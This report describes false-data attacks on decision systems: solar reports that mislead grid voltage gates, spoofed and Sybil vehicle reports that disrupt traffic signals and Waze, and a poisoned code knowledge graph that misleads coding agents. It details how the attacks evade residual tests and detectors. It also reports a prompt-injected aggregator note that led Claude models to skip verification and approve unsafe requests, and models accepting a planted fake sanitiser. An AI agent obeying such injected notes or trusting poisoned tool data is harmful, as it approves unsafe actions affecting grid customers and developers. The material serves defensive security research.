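The agent and the standard gate both relied on this model. The standard gate ran the residual test, then predicted the voltages that the change would produce and approved the request if they were all within the limit. With true data and correct records, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones.

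Some of the other gates could also read customers' smart meters, which use a separate network. In the main attack, the attacker controlled all the solar reports and knew the operator's model and measurements, but couldn't alter the smart meters or the utility's own sensors.

### Why solar reports can move the estimate almost unseen

The residual test needs redundancy, meaning other data that would conflict with a false reading. Engineers measure how far a reading determines its own fitted value by its leverage. In the notation used for the grid estimator, the leverage of reading $i$ is

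$$\ell_i = [H(H^T W H)^{-1}H^T W]_{ii}.$$

If the attacker changes meter $i$'s reading by $\delta$, the fitted value moves by $\ell_i\delta$, where $\ell_i$ is the meter's leverage, and the residual moves by only $(1-\ell_i)\delta$. Each meter in the three-meter triangle has a leverage of two-thirds, so when the attacker raised one reading by 0.2, only a third of that change, about 0.067, showed up as a mismatch at that meter.

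In the solar feeder, the median value of $1-\ell_i$ for reported active power was 0.010. A false increase of 100 kW in a typical report would raise the estimated output by about 99 kW and leave a mismatch of only 1 kW. The utility has little other data to check the report against, since it has few sensors and the forecasts are very rough.

The attacker therefore has more freedom than in the classical attack, where the false data had to fit the other readings exactly. The simulated attack looked for false reports that would bring the predicted voltage below the limit while disturbing the residuals as little as possible. The test statistic normally lay about 30 below the alarm threshold, and in one version the attack raised it by a median of only 0.9. The largest change to any reported solar voltage was typically 0.53%, compared with an ordinary sensor error of 0.3%.

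Under the worst of three attack versions, the standard gate approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests. Without an attack, it would have refused 99% of them. This is a shared-source failure, because any agent that relies on the false estimate will propose the same unsafe action that the gate then approves.

The attack was much less effective when it falsified only the reports from the solar systems making the request, as could happen if the attacker had broken into one aggregator (a company that manages many customers' systems). The standard gate then approved 39% of unsafe requests. It would have approved 97% without its residual test, so the test is still useful when enough of the other reports are true.

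### What each gate approved

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused with true data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gate | 95% | 3% |
| Standard gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Standard gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ask the solar systems again and test for consistency | 94% | 3% |
| Ask the solar systems again and recompute the safety claim | 82% | 18% |
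| Read four smart meters and test for consistency | 58% | 4% |
| Read four smart meters and recompute the safety claim | 3% | 21% |

A safety margin is a poor remedy because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just below it. Even with the 1% margin, the safety check approved more than a fifth of the unsafe requests. Querying the solar systems again was also nearly useless, since the attacker could repeat the same false readings.

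The last two gates read the same smart meters but use the readings differently. The consistency test asks whether the readings differ from the estimated voltages by more than ordinary errors would explain. The other gate ignores the estimated voltage and adds the predicted rise to the meter reading. If $y_j$ is the reading at point $j$ and $\Delta\hat v_j$ is the predicted rise, it requires

$$y_j + \Delta\hat v_j \leq 1.05$$

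at all four points.

Suppose the true voltage at one point is 1.040, the attack has lowered the estimate to 1.034, and the request would raise the voltage by 0.014. The standard gate predicts 1.048 and approves the request. A smart meter at that point reads 1.040, which is 0.006 above the estimate. That gap is only about twice the meter's typical error, so a consistency test that rarely gives false alarms will probably let it pass. But the recomputation adds the predicted rise to the meter reading, gets 1.054, and rejects the request. The consistency test accepts the estimate unless there is strong evidence against it, so an attacker can get past it by keeping the false shift small.

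Under Xia's rule, a request needs approval from both the standard gate and the meter check. If the standard gate would refuse an unsafe request, false smart-meter readings alone therefore can't get it approved, but they could still cause needless refusals.

The gate refused 21% of safe requests, which is a considerable drawback, but all of the safe requests were close to the limit by design. It refused 56% of those that would end within 0.25% of the limit, 24% of those between 0.25% and 0.5%, and 6% and 1% in the next two bands. An operator could use the meter check only when the predicted margin is small and send refused requests to a person.

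The gate picked meters at the points where the request would raise the voltage most. When it picked those with the highest predicted voltage, which the attacker can falsify, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%. Reading more meters makes an attack harder but creates more chances for an ordinary meter error to block a safe request. For the full version of the gate, which includes an extra test described below, going from one meter to sixteen cut unsafe approvals from 19% to 0.2% but raised refusals of safe requests from 11% to 37%. More accurate meters would reduce both kinds of error.

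All these figures come from one simulated feeder in a steady state, and every request near the limit involved the same part of it. The simulation also left out delays. On-demand smart-meter readings take minutes, which could be a problem where the operator recalculates caps every five minutes.

### Overruling the estimate or adding to it

An engineer might reasonably ask why the four smart-meter readings need a separate check when the operator could add them to the state estimator's data.

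The triangle shows the difficulty. The attacker had changed the second and third readings so that $x_2$ appeared to be 0.8 when its true value was 0.6. Now add an honest fourth meter that measures $x_2$ directly and has the same weight as the others. The readings become (1.0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6), and least squares gives

$$\hat x_1 = 0.96, \qquad \hat x_2 = 0.72.$$

The new reading has corrected only 0.08 of the 0.2 error. The estimated power on the line between the two buses is 0.24, still well below the true value of 0.4. Comparing the fourth reading directly with the original estimate would have shown the whole gap of 0.2.

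The residual test improves, because the residual is now about 0.155 long, above the earlier threshold of 0.1. But the largest mismatch, 0.12, is at the honest meter, so software that discards the worst-fitting reading would discard the honest one and return to 0.8 with a residual of zero.

Xia found the same weakness on the solar feeder, where adding four smart-meter readings to the estimator removed a median of only 16% of the false shift at the metered points. To compare the gates fairly, Xia adjusted them on half the cases to refuse 10% of safe requests, then tested them on the other half. The direct check, which recomputed the safety claim, approved 8.4% of unsafe requests, while the estimator with the same readings approved 31.9%. The 8.4% is higher than the 3% in the table because the adjustment made the direct check more lenient. In the test half, both gates refused about 15% to 18%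 of safe requests, more than the intended 10%. Even with sixteen meters, the estimator approved 15% of unsafe requests, about as many as the direct check did with one.

The estimator did much better when the operator already suspected the solar reports and gave them very little weight. Unsafe approvals then fell to 10.4%, which was not significantly different from the rate with the direct check. Similarly, the estimate of $x_2$ in the triangle would move close to 0.6 if the second and third readings were given almost no weight. But the operator has to know in advance which source to distrust and tune the weights and alarm thresholds to match. The direct check avoids this and is easy to audit, with one inequality per meter.

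Overruling the estimate is sometimes worse. When only one aggregator's reports were false, the estimator that gave solar reports little weight approved 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct check. It could draw on many other true readings, while the direct check used only four. The case for overruling is therefore strongest when the attacker controls a whole channel that strongly influences the estimate.

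### Wrong records without an attacker

Mistakes in the records can also make the operator's model wrong. The worst mistakes in the study were wrong phase labels. Local networks carry power on three live wires, called phases, and many small solar systems connect to only one of them. If the records name the wrong phase, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. A smart meter may not reveal the mistake, even though its readings are true, because the operator uses the same records to work out which phase the meter is on.

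When the records listed one solar system on the wrong phase, the standard gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. Recomputing the claim from smart meter data reduced this to 28%.

Xia therefore added a trial step. The gate first allows a quarter or half of the requested increase, then reads the meters again and compares the actual rise with the predicted one. Any fixed meter error cancels out because the gate compares only the change. Together, the meter check and the trial step approved 12% of unsafe requests under phase errors. The gate also refused 30% of the safe requests in these cases, although there was a real error for the operator to find. Most of its mistakes followed quarter-size trials, in which the gap between the actual and predicted rise was often too small to distinguish from noise.

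The trial step added almost no protection against false solar reports, because those reports left the predicted rise nearly correct. With both checks, the gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the main attack (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 7.3%) and refused 22% of safe requests when the data was true.

| Error in the operator's records or settings | Unsafe requests approved by the standard gate | With the meter check and trial step |
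|---|---|---|
| Wrong phase label | 42% | 12% |
| Electrical impedance of a side line recorded too low | 24% | 10% |
| Inverter's automatic voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator setting recorded too low | 14% | 1% |

No unsafe request passed the residual test under two larger errors, one in the recorded position of a switch and the other in the recorded status of a capacitor bank. But the standard gate refused 100% of safe requests under the switch error and 57% under the capacitor error, and would have kept refusing them until someone corrected the records.

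Wrong labels are common enough to matter. *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used data from 8,331 meters on three feeders run by Oncor, a large electricity network company in Texas. Oncor's records of connections and phases were only about 80% accurate. The study corrected them by combining addresses and map positions with voltage patterns, and the reconstructed connections were over 95% accurate. Such corrections would remove a weakness that more smart-meter readings can't, provided the data used to make them doesn't come from the faulty records.

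When the records are wrong but nobody has attacked the solar reports, querying the solar systems again can help nearly as much as reading the smart meters. For the regulator error, recomputing the claim from either the new solar reports or the meter readings reduced unsafe approvals to about 1%.

### Attacks adapted to the gate

The main attack targeted the standard gate. Xia then told the attacker each gate's rules and settings, including which meters the gate would read, and let it choose the most promising attack from a fixed set of 18. The final test used 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe.

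The new gate had a serious flaw. It took the current voltage from the smart meters but still took the predicted rise from the operator's model, which relied partly on the solar systems' own reports of their output. False reports could therefore make the model underestimate the rise. Such an attack got 87% of unsafe requests past the gate, even with the trial step, and 98% past the estimator with smart-meter readings.

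The repaired gate calculated the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't falsify through the solar reports. The repair made almost no difference when the data was true. Under the adapted attacks, the repaired gate approved 20% of unsafe requests, compared with 78% for the estimator that included smart-meter readings and 36% for the version that gave solar reports little weight. Among the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the repaired gate approved 1.7%.

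The 20% figure is a better guide to security than the 3% from the main attack, since a capable attacker would study the gate. Even 20% may be too low, because the attacker searched only a small set of attacks. After the repair, some false reports could still alter the predicted rise. Xia had expected at least 90% of the adapted attacks to change the prediction by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% did.

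### Claude models as the agent

The results so far apply to any source of requests, whether an AI agent or an ordinary program. Xia also tested three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as the agent that decides on requests. The models could run the state estimator, predict the effect of a change, read smart meters and carry out a trial step. Each tool's output carried a label naming the data's source. The models could then approve a request in full or in part, refuse it or pass it to a person.

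Xia expected the models to fail as the standard gate had, because their tools gave them the same false estimate. A simple program that trusted the estimate did approve all 29 unsafe requests under each of two attacks. But the models, without being told to, read smart meters in 89% to 100% of trials. When the readings were higher than the estimate, the models reduced, refused or escalated the request. None of their decisions on the 174 unsafe requests under those two attacks broke the voltage limit.

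Because of this caution, the models released only 68% to 76% of the power requested in safe cases when the data was true, while the simple program with the new gate released 96%. The good result may also depend on the tools Xia designed, which made it easy to see that the smart meters were a separate source. An agent without access to the meters would have lacked that evidence.

The models could also skip the check. In one set of trials, the data included a note from the aggregator saying that verification wasn't required, so the attack combined false data with prompt injection. Haiku then approved two of the 29 unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar systems making the request, although the grid model predicted the largest rise elsewhere. Opus made no unsafe approvals.

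Wrong phase labels caused four violations by Haiku, one by Sonnet and none by Opus, out of 23 unsafe requests each. Putting the checking rules in the prompt changed these numbers to one, four and two, but the differences were not statistically significant. A program that followed the same rules exactly allowed six violations, because rules simple enough for a prompt were less precise than the gate's tests.

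Xia then applied the new gate to the decisions the models had made without these rules. The gate removed all violations under false solar data, including those after the note, and left one under phase errors. Across all models, it prevented seven violations and caused none.

In a final experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. In one version this was optional, and in the other an approval took effect only if the gate had passed that exact change. When the check was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of trials and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring it raised Haiku's use to nearly 100% but didn't reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations with the optional check and 12 with the required one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences aren't statistically significant.

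Requiring the models to use the gate didn't help because the remaining violations came almost entirely from the gate's errors, mostly under wrong phase labels. In those cases, 44 of the 135 changes that the gate passed after a quarter-size trial were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size trial. A larger trial would therefore have helped these two models more than a stricter rule about using the gate, although larger trials are also more likely to exceed the limit.

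The evidence about the models is narrower than the evidence about the gates because it covers one family of models, with 50 cases for each condition in the first set of trials, and the attackers didn't adapt to the models' behavior. A more persuasive note or a less careful model could make voluntary checking much rarer. Xia included an extreme case, a program that acted on the estimate and never used the gate. It caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary. The compulsory check prevented all 72 but also blocked every safe request, because the program never submitted one to the gate for approval.

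## Traffic signals: controllers that trust what vehicles report

A connected vehicle regularly broadcasts its position and speed by radio. A computer at an intersection can use these messages to decide how long each traffic light stays green, so drivers supply the data for a decision they have a stake in. Each car signs its messages with a digital certificate, but the signature only proves who sent them, as with the signed temperature readings. A driver who has tampered with the car's electronics can send a correctly signed message that places the car 200 metres from its true position.

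The US Department of Transportation sponsored one such system, the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG). Developers tested it at real intersections in Arizona and California, where it reduced total delay by 26.6%. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) analysed its security when the department was proposing to require the radios in all new light vehicles. I-SIG was a conventional optimisation program with no learned model.

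### How I-SIG planned green times

I-SIG first converted each message into an expected arrival time. For example, a car 150 metres from the stop line travelling at 15 metres per second would arrive in 10 seconds. The program then counted cars by arrival time and movement, using a table with a row for each second from 0 to 130 and a column for each of eight movements, such as the northbound left turn. Row 0 was for cars already waiting.

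The program then searched for the order and lengths of green lights that would minimise total delay. It counted a car's delay as the time between its arrival and its release from the queue. It carried out only the first part of the plan before reading new messages and planning again.

When fewer than 95% of cars had radios, I-SIG also had to estimate where the others were. In each lane, it took the farthest stopped car with a radio as the end of the queue and assumed that waiting cars filled the lane up to that point, one every 6.56 metres. If a single car with a radio stopped 200 metres back, I-SIG therefore estimated a queue of about 30 cars.

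I-SIG checked that a reported position lay within the mapped area of the intersection, but it had no second source for the car's position.

### What one car could do

Chen and colleagues gave the attacker one car with its own valid certificate, which could be parked at a nearby petrol station. They simulated traffic at a typical intersection, took 873 snapshots and tried every false arrival time and movement. In 99.9% of the snapshots, at least one false report increased the total delay, and the most harmful one increased it by 68.1% on average. I-SIG reduced delay by 26.6% in road tests, so the attack would make the delay 23.4% longer than it would have been without I-SIG ((1 − 0.266) × 1.681 = 1.234). This comparison is rough because it combines results from road tests and a simulation.

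One car among more than a hundred had so much influence because of a shortcut in the planning. I-SIG planned only two stages ahead, which gave each movement a single green light. It first selected the plans that left the fewest cars unserved, then compared their delays. If the attacker reported a car that would arrive very late, the program kept the light green for it, up to the maximum allowed, while real cars waited on the other approaches. The developers said that the roadside computers were too slow to plan further ahead reliably. Without false reports, planning two stages ahead caused only about 6.5% more delay than planning five.

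Five-stage planning removed most of this weakness, because the program could make a late car wait for another green light. But as long as some cars lacked radios, the attacker could exploit the queue estimate by reporting a stopped car at the far end of a nearly empty lane. To measure the effect, the researchers filmed a real intersection for an hour, counted the cars and simulated an hour of continuous attack with the same traffic.

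| Share of cars with radios | Increase in total delay, two-stage planning | Increase in total delay, five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The better planner was nearly immune to the attack when every car had a radio, but did much worse than the shortcut when some didn't. It could repeatedly delay real cars to serve the phantom queue. The left-turn lanes filled up, and the overflow blocked the lanes going straight ahead. In one run, nearly 600 cars arrived on the northbound approach after the jam began. About half took nearly three minutes to make what was normally a half-minute trip, and 22% took more than seven.

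The attacker in this study knew I-SIG's program and ran a copy of it on a laptop to choose each false report. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) did not assume this knowledge in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*. Their attacker learned a substitute model of the control logic instead.

These attacks cause delays, because false positions only change the order and length of the green lights. Collisions are a separate worry. Gao and Liu (2026) found in *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* that detector inputs can trigger software faults, including conflicting green lights, but they didn't test the hardware monitors in the signal cabinet.

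### Signal controllers that learn

Newer controllers learn by trial and error which light to turn green. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) trained one on a simulated intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller received each of eight lanes' queue length and the waiting time of its first car, then chose one of eight combinations of green lights. When the reports were true, the average wait was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable.

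The attacker could add phantom cars to the two lanes of one approach, but could not remove real cars or alter the other approaches. Ten phantom cars per lane raised the average wait to 15.4 seconds, and twenty raised it to 27.2 seconds. With ten per lane, the wait on the attacker's approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. So an impatient driver would have a motive for the attack, as would someone who wanted to cause a jam.

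Keeping the controller's model secret would protect very little, because knowing how it worked hardly helped the attacker. In these tests, the attacker trained an imitation of the controller by watching the lights and the traffic on its own approach to the intersection. But reporting the largest permitted queue every time did at least as much harm, with average waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds. Even an attacker with full access to the controller's internal parameters did no better with ten phantom cars per lane, as long as it could only add cars to its own approach.

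Even under the twenty-car attack, the learned controller beat the fixed timetable, but learned controllers don't always do so when their data is corrupted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, corrupted the sensor readings of several controllers on simulated road networks in Jinan and Hangzhou. In one Hangzhou test, large random errors raised the average travel time under a learned controller called Advanced-CoLight to 971 seconds, about twice the fixed timetable's 496 seconds. With the same kind of errors, the average under another learned controller was 355 seconds. A rule-based controller also did very badly when half of the sensor directions sent no data, with an average of 1,187 seconds.

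A fixed timetable ignores traffic reports, so nobody can manipulate it by falsifying them. That makes it a natural fallback, but the operator has to know when to switch to it. MDRC, a program that replaces suspect readings with a reconstruction of the likely traffic, has the same limitation because it relies on a separate detector to raise the alarm. It reduced the 971 seconds to 427, but the experiments skipped detection and applied the repair directly to the corrupted data. False reports that look like ordinary traffic might never trigger the detector.

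### One person posing as many drivers

To fake twenty cars, an attacker would need either to control a device that reports the total for a whole approach or to use many false identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one car with one certificate could pass for twenty.

Connected cars sign their messages with temporary certificates, called pseudonyms, and switch between them to protect drivers' privacy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sybil-TraceGuard* that an attacker who holds several valid pseudonyms can appear as several cars, even though every message is signed. Blocking one pseudonym achieves little because the attacker can continue under another. The paper's method therefore tries to trace the pseudonyms to a single on-board radio by looking for inconsistencies in how the supposed cars move. Signal strength is an unreliable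 way to tell whether messages come from one radio because the surroundings also affect it.

Phone apps made the attack easier still. Waze, Google's navigation app, estimates traffic from the speeds of its users' phones and reroutes drivers around jams, making it part of a control loop that covers the whole road network. In *Ghost Riders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) created phantom drivers with software that imitates a phone and feeds the app false positions. To avoid affecting real users, they worked on empty roads, mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and stopped if anyone using Waze came near. A single slow phantom was always enough to create a traffic jam on the map.

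On a busier road, the phantoms had to outvote real drivers. From the speeds that Waze displayed, the researchers inferred how it combined conflicting reports from $N_s$ slow cars and $N_f$ fast ones:

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}} \max(N_s, N_f) + S_{\text{avg}} \min(N_s, N_f)}{N_s + N_f}.$$

Here $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of the larger group and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the average over all cars. Suppose two real drivers pass at 65 mph and three phantoms at 10 mph. The average is 32 mph, and the formula gives (10 × 3 + 32 × 2)/5 = 18.8 mph, far below the 40 mph at which Waze marked a highway as congested. With three real drivers and two phantoms, it gives 56.2 mph, which is too fast to count as a jam. Weighting the majority more heavily is a sensible way to suppress a few odd readings, but it helps the attacker once phantoms outnumber real cars.

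In a 50-minute test, three slow phantom vehicles returned every ten minutes while two fast ones simulated honest drivers, and the false jam lasted the whole time. These jams did not appear on Google Maps, but false accidents reported in Waze did. Wang and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Google and Waze, which led to security improvements, so the formula may no longer apply.

The artist Simon Weckert did something similar to Google Maps without falsifying any positions. For *Google Maps Hacks* (Weckert, 2020), he pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through Berlin, and the map showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) reports that each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, and that someone repeated the trick with as few as 20 phones. The evidence is mainly Weckert's own video and account, but Google did not dispute it. The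 company replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Faking a Traffic Jam on Google Maps With 99 Spare Phones* (2020).

Every phone in the cart really was moving slowly along that street. The mistake was counting the 99 phones as 99 separate travellers. Suppose that 1% of people would fake a traffic jam if they could. On a clear road, the chance that three phones all report a fake jam is one in a million if they belong to three unconnected people, but 1% if one person carries all three. More phones in the same cart add no evidence, however many accounts they use.

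Wang and colleagues proposed having phones keep authenticated records of which other phones they have been physically near. Software phantoms have no physical location, so they would be linked to the rest of the network only through the attacker's few real phones. This would work well against the phantoms in Waze, but it would probably not have stopped Weckert, whose phones were real and could have recorded being near other people's phones in the street.

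### What roadside sensors can check

A camera on that Berlin street would have recorded one person with a handcart. Roadside sensors observe vehicles directly, so an attacker can't make extra vehicles appear by registering more accounts or certificates. The sensors also belong to the road authority, so they are a more independent source than the cars.

Chen and colleagues suggested using the detectors already buried under the stop line of many lanes. These register every car that crosses, including those without radios, so they are still useful when few cars are connected. If I-SIG estimates a queue of 30 cars and almost none cross on green, the queue is false. But by then the green time has been wasted, and the detector can't identify which message caused the error. It also can't check a car that is reported to be 200 metres away.

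Cameras cover more of the road, but still not enough. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, assumes a camera range of 91 metres, while the cars' radios reach more than 300 metres. The attacks on I-SIG usually placed the false car near the outer end of the radio range.

Their detector extends the check beyond the camera with a simple model of how drivers follow one another. A driver moving at speed $v$ keeps a distance of about

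$$s = v\tau + d$$

from the car in front, where $\tau$ is a reaction time of 1.0 to 1.7 seconds and $d$ is a stopping distance of 6.0 to 9.6 metres. Take 1.5 seconds and 8 metres. If the camera picks up a car 80 metres from the intersection, moving at 15 metres per second, the next one should be about 30 metres behind it, at 110 metres. The detector works outward in this way from car to car and gives each connected car a suspicion score based on how far its report is from the prediction. If there is no car ahead, it expects the speed limit, so a car that claims to be standing still on an open road looks suspicious.

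Honest drivers sometimes deviate from the model too, such as when they change lanes. The detector therefore takes the five most suspicious cars and recalculates the signal plan without each of them in turn. It flags a car if leaving it out would reduce the total delay by more than a set percentage.

In simulation, the detector caught the following shares of attacks on individual signal plans:

| Share of cars with radios | Attacks caught at a 7% false alarm rate | At 5% | At 1% |
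|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 99.1% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 78.5% |
| 25% | 95.4% | 85.6% | 69.6% |

The simulated controller made a new plan roughly 60 to 130 times an hour, so even a 5% false alarm rate would mean three to six false alarms an hour at one intersection. Shen and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several plans before acting. The congestion took about 18 minutes to build up, which leaves time to do this.

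Many of the errors that occur when few cars are connected happen because an honest driver stops in an empty lane while waiting to merge into the queue next to it. I-SIG then fills the empty lane with imaginary cars, as it does during an attack, and leaving out the honest car would reduce the delay. To solve this problem, I-SIG would need a way to estimate queues that depends less on one car, since better detection of false reports wouldn't help.

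Radar could supply the same positions and speeds as the cameras, but it would have the same range problem. Many controllers already get their queue lengths from cameras or radar, and for those controllers neither sensor would be an independent check. A corrupted camera could mislead both the controller and the detector, another shared-source failure.

The easiest check is whether the reports are physically plausible. Saleh and colleagues suggest limits on how fast a queue can grow. Such a limit would catch an attacker who adds twenty fake cars at once, but perhaps not one who adds them at the rate of normal traffic. Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic about checking a car's reports only against one another, since an attacker can invent a normal journey.

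An outside source at least limits which journeys the attacker can invent. In Shen and colleagues' tests, false positions that caused a large delay were usually more than 18 metres from where the model expected the car, so even camera errors three times larger than normal made little difference. An attacker who stayed closer to the expected position would be harder to catch but would probably cause less delay. The study doesn't show how much less, because it tested only the two original attacks, which weren't designed to evade the detector.

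## Coding agents: false facts in a database the agent trusts

A coding agent is a language model that can search source code, run commands and propose changes. A large company has too much code for an agent to read in full, so some companies keep a database, called a code knowledge graph, that records the calls between functions, the packages each project needs and where each program sends its logs. An agent can then answer a question about the software with a few queries. It treats the results as fact, which makes the database an oracle. An attacker who can edit the database can therefore steer every agent that consults it.

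In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on a working database of about 42 million entries. Agents reached it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI agents to tools and data. The connection used a shared login that also permitted changes, so anyone allowed to query the database could alter it. Altering the source code is much harder, because another programmer normally reviews each change and the system records who made it. A false entry stays in the database until someone finds it, whereas a phantom car disappears when its messages stop.

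### The sanitiser that did not exist

Many web programs pass user input to a database. If nothing checks the input, a user can type database commands into a form and read or delete other people's data, an attack called SQL injection. One protection is a sanitiser, a function that makes the input harmless before it reaches the database.

In an authorised security test, an agent had to find out whether a particular request handler had this protection. At first its query returned nothing, and it correctly answered that it could not confirm any sanitisation. The researchers then added three false entries, linked in this order: the request handler, a sanitiser that did not exist in the source code, and a function that runs database commands. The agent traced the chain, found the sanitiser between the user and the database, and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

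The agent reasoned soundly from what it received, as the heating controller did from a false temperature of 17 °C. If the calls had run through a working sanitiser, a human reviewer would have reached the same conclusion.

In a follow-up, the agent could also look at work items, the project's records of planned and finished tasks. None of them mentioned the sanitiser, but the agent kept its conclusion, reasoning that "not all code changes are tracked in work items". That explanation was plausible, so work items are a poor check on whether a function exists.

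Other false entries gave a company library a version number of 99.0.1 and an attacker-controlled address. The agent recommended this version as the latest, and would have given the same answer to every developer who asked. The five scenarios that created new entries needed only 19 in total, and the researchers deleted them all after the test.

### Direct and open-ended questions

To measure how often models accept the false sanitiser, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran 30 trials on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a tool for querying the database and asked it directly whether SQL injection was mitigated in the request handler, requiring a yes or no and a brief justification. The tool returned the same three false entries whatever the query. One of the 270 trials timed out, and the model accepted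 the false claim in the other 269.

A repeat with a live database gave consistent results, and the false library version succeeded in all 270 trials. The figure of 269 depends on a judgement to count as successes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that accepted the claim but added caveats. If those six are counted as failures, that model's rate falls from 100% to 80%.

The wording of the question mattered far more. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the handler's security instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 3.3% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 6.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.2%. The models mostly hedged when they didn't have to give a verdict, so these lower rates don't show that they detected the false entries. An agent that decides whether to merge a change has to reach a verdict eventually, so the direct question is probably closer to how a model would be used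 in an automated loop.

Still, the direct question was a severe test because the model had one source, no way to check it and only two permitted answers. The study had no human comparison, and a security analyst who saw only the same query results might well have said yes too. The 269 acceptances are strong evidence that models follow a single plausible source, but they don't show that models are more likely than people to accept false data.

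### Plausible data and delivery through a tool

The models did notice clumsy forgeries. The researchers tried four versions of the false sanitiser on three models, with 20 to 30 trials for each version:

| Version of the false entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A reasonable name, but a detail out of place, such as the wrong file type | 32% | 30% | 15% |
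| The project's usual naming style and a reference to a security standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus references to reviews and security tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who can read the database can learn its naming style from the genuine entries, so the third version doesn't require unusual skill.

Another scenario presented unsafe code, such as code with passwords written into it, as the company's established pattern. The three models accepted the false data in only 0–20% of trials, with ten trials each. They could reject such code regardless of what the database contained because their training covered its dangers, but training doesn't cover whether one company's private code includes a certain sanitiser. The refusals therefore give no reason to expect the models to question a false entry about something their training didn't cover.

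Even when a model knows the answer, its knowledge is a weak safeguard. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the web search results that 14 models received. On average, the models adopted a plausible wrong answer 68.0% of the time, an invented name or implausible value 36.9% of the time, and an unrelated answer 12.6% of the time. When a model had answered a question correctly without searching, it still switched to the plausible wrong answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models knew that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the false results.

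Whether a model accepts false data can also depend on how the data arrives. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false sanitiser when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues put the data in the user's message as text, but always accepted it when the same data came from a tool. They conclude that tests that paste false data into a prompt can miss the weakness.

Tool results don't always carry more weight than text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted the sanitiser almost every time, whether it came in a tool result or in text. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the data 100% of the time when it came in the user's message, but only 40% of the time when it came in one kind of tool result. Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted false results from a calculation tool 40.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the results came from the user. For web search, the rates were nearly the same,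 at 75.4% and 77.4%.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 false records that assigned colour codes to invented items. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when a tool delivered the record and in all 60 when it was ordinary text announced in advance. The task was artificial, and the model had no evidence that the record was false. These results suggest that developers should test an agent with the same tools and message format it will use in practice.

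### Access, history and suspicion

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues compared several defences, which differ greatly in what they require from the model.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Read-only access for agents | Blocks changes through the agents' connection |
| Earlier and current snapshots of the database, new false entry | Agents flagged the entry as suspicious |
| Earlier and current snapshots, existing entry altered | Models still accepted 97–100% of false claims |
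| Instructions to distrust and verify tool results | No measurable effect |
| A general second look at the evidence | Flagged 73–100% of false data and the same share of clean data |
| A second look that names the suspected entry | Flagged 97–100% of false data |
| A second tool that reads the source code | Models trusted the false claim in 0–25% of trials |

Read-only access should come first because it is easy to set up, causes no false alarms and works with any model. However, an administrator can still change entries, and so can an attacker who gets into the program that builds the database from the source code.

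An agent can catch a newly added false entry by comparing snapshots, because the sanitiser is missing from the earlier one. An altered entry is harder to judge because a genuine repair would change the record in the same way. In the test, the earlier snapshot listed a real function as unprotected, and the later one listed it as protected and reviewed by the security team. The researchers suggest looking for a matching change in the source code, but did not test this.

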